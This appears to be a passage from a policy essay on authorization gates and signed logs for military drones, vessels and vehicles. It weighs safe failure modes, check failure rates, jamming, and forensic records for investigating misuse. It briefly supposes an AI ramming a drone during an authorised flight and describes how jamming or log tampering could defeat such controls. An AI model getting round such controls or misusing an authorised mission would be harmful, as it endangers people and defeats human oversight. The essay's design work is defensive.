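If the gate stops an aircraft's engine in flight, the aircraft must still land or crash, and it has the energy of its height as well as its motion. At an altitude of 1,000 metres, the 200 kg drone's height gives it about 2 MJ, eight times the energy of its motion, though air resistance absorbs some of this on the way down. A Ukrainian interceptor crew quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Interceptor Drones Tear Through Russian Shahed Swarms With 95% Kill Rate* warns that a Shahed that doesn't detonate can still fall on a person or a house, so the crew tries to wait until the drones have passed populated areas before attacking.

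A gate that revokes permission in flight must therefore leave the engine running and hand control to a verified backup controller that flies the aircraft to a chosen landing site.

A vessel whose engine is cut may drift. The Dali hit the bridge after losing electrical power and propulsion (NTSB, 2025), so a gate that cuts a ship's engine near a bridge could cause the kind of collision it is meant to prevent. Stopping in open water is also risky. Reuters reported that during a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its side and vaulted over the deck. It would be better for the vessel to slow down, keep its steering powered, and hold position or anchor away from traffic.

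A ground vehicle without a valid order can usually just stop. Many heavy lorries have spring-loaded brakes that engage if the air pressure holding them open fails. A gate could work the same way, holding a vehicle's brakes open only while its order is valid. But the vehicle might stop on a railway crossing or block a convoy on a narrow road.

An enemy could deliberately trigger these safe states. If a vessel's gate needs regular renewals by radio, jamming them at the right moment could stop the vessel in its owner's harbour entrance.

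### The price of wider coverage

Refusing a valid order costs more when the gate controls movement, and repeated checks give it more chances to refuse. Suppose an aircraft needs fresh permission every ten minutes during a ten-hour flight, and each of the 60 checks has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly failing. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 5.8 per cent.

In 100 flights, about six aircraft would have to land early. If one forced landing in ten destroys a $10 million aircraft, the expected loss is $5.8 million. A single check at launch with the same failure rate would fail on one flight in a thousand, while the aircraft was still on the ground. These failure rates are invented, and real failures would tend to cluster, since one faulty transmitter could affect many aircraft.

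A movement gate also gives the enemy more to gain from jamming. Blocking renewals may bring the aircraft down, perhaps intact and on the enemy's side of the front, whereas with a warhead gate the aircraft would keep flying unarmed.

The volume of orders is another problem. An army rarely uses its weapons but constantly moves its vehicles for training, repair and supply. A depot that moves each of 500 vehicles twice a week would need 1,000 signed orders a week. Officials would soon sign monthly orders covering every vehicle, so a faction that seized the depot would find most of the fleet already authorised to move.

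The most practical combination is probably one order at launch that covers the whole trip, and a second, narrower order for the warhead. The platform could then keep moving without radio contact. This would stop a faction from launching drones without permission, but it wouldn't prevent an AI from ramming a drone into something during an authorised flight.

### Records and later investigation

When a gate can't block an action, a record may help investigators establish afterwards who was responsible. Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, proposes this approach for checking whether states obey limits on autonomous weapons. Autonomy is mostly software, so inspectors can't count it in factories as they count centrifuges. He suggests they instead examine how states use their weapons, partly by collecting the many drones that come down in a war.

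Recovered drones may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. A drone that can't receive remote commands probably operated autonomously, while Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone did not. Investigators could combine this evidence with intercepted communications and signs that the drones reacted faster than a person could. He expects such checks to deter especially serious violations and support norms, but not to prevent all misuse.

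The platform could store every signed order alongside a log of its movements. Investigators could then verify the signatures and see whether any order covered a ramming attack. Finding no such order would be weaker evidence than finding one, because someone may have deleted the order. Numbering the entries with a monotonic counter would reveal some deletions. A captor might also invent entries to incriminate the owner. The platform should therefore sign its log, although a captor who extracts the signing key could still forge entries.

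These records deter people who expect to be investigated. An officer who lends out a drone for an unlawful attack might fear an investigation, but a faction that expects to win and then choose the investigators is less likely to.

Destroying the platform often destroys the evidence. A drone that rams a building at high speed may burn, and a boat may sink with its log. Kallenborn also notes that military drones may have self-destruct functions and encryption that keeps investigators out. A crash-resistant recorder like those in airliners would help but would be too heavy and expensive for a small drone. Sending the log by radio works until the enemy jams the link, and the last few seconds before impact are the easiest to lose.

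Encrypting the log causes a milder problem. The drone can encrypt its log with a public key and leave the private key with an outside investigator. The drone then stores nothing that can decrypt the log, so erasing its other secrets on capture doesn't stop the investigator from reading it. Foreign inspectors who recover the drone would still need the investigator's cooperation to read the log.

Records kept on the ground are the most durable. Each official's signing device can keep a copy of every order it helped sign, and the launch equipment can record which drone left and when. If radar or witnesses place a drone at the scene of an attack, investigators can check its launch record against the signed orders, even if the drone was completely destroyed. A faction that controls the launch equipment could delete the launch records, but not the copies of the orders on the officials' devices.
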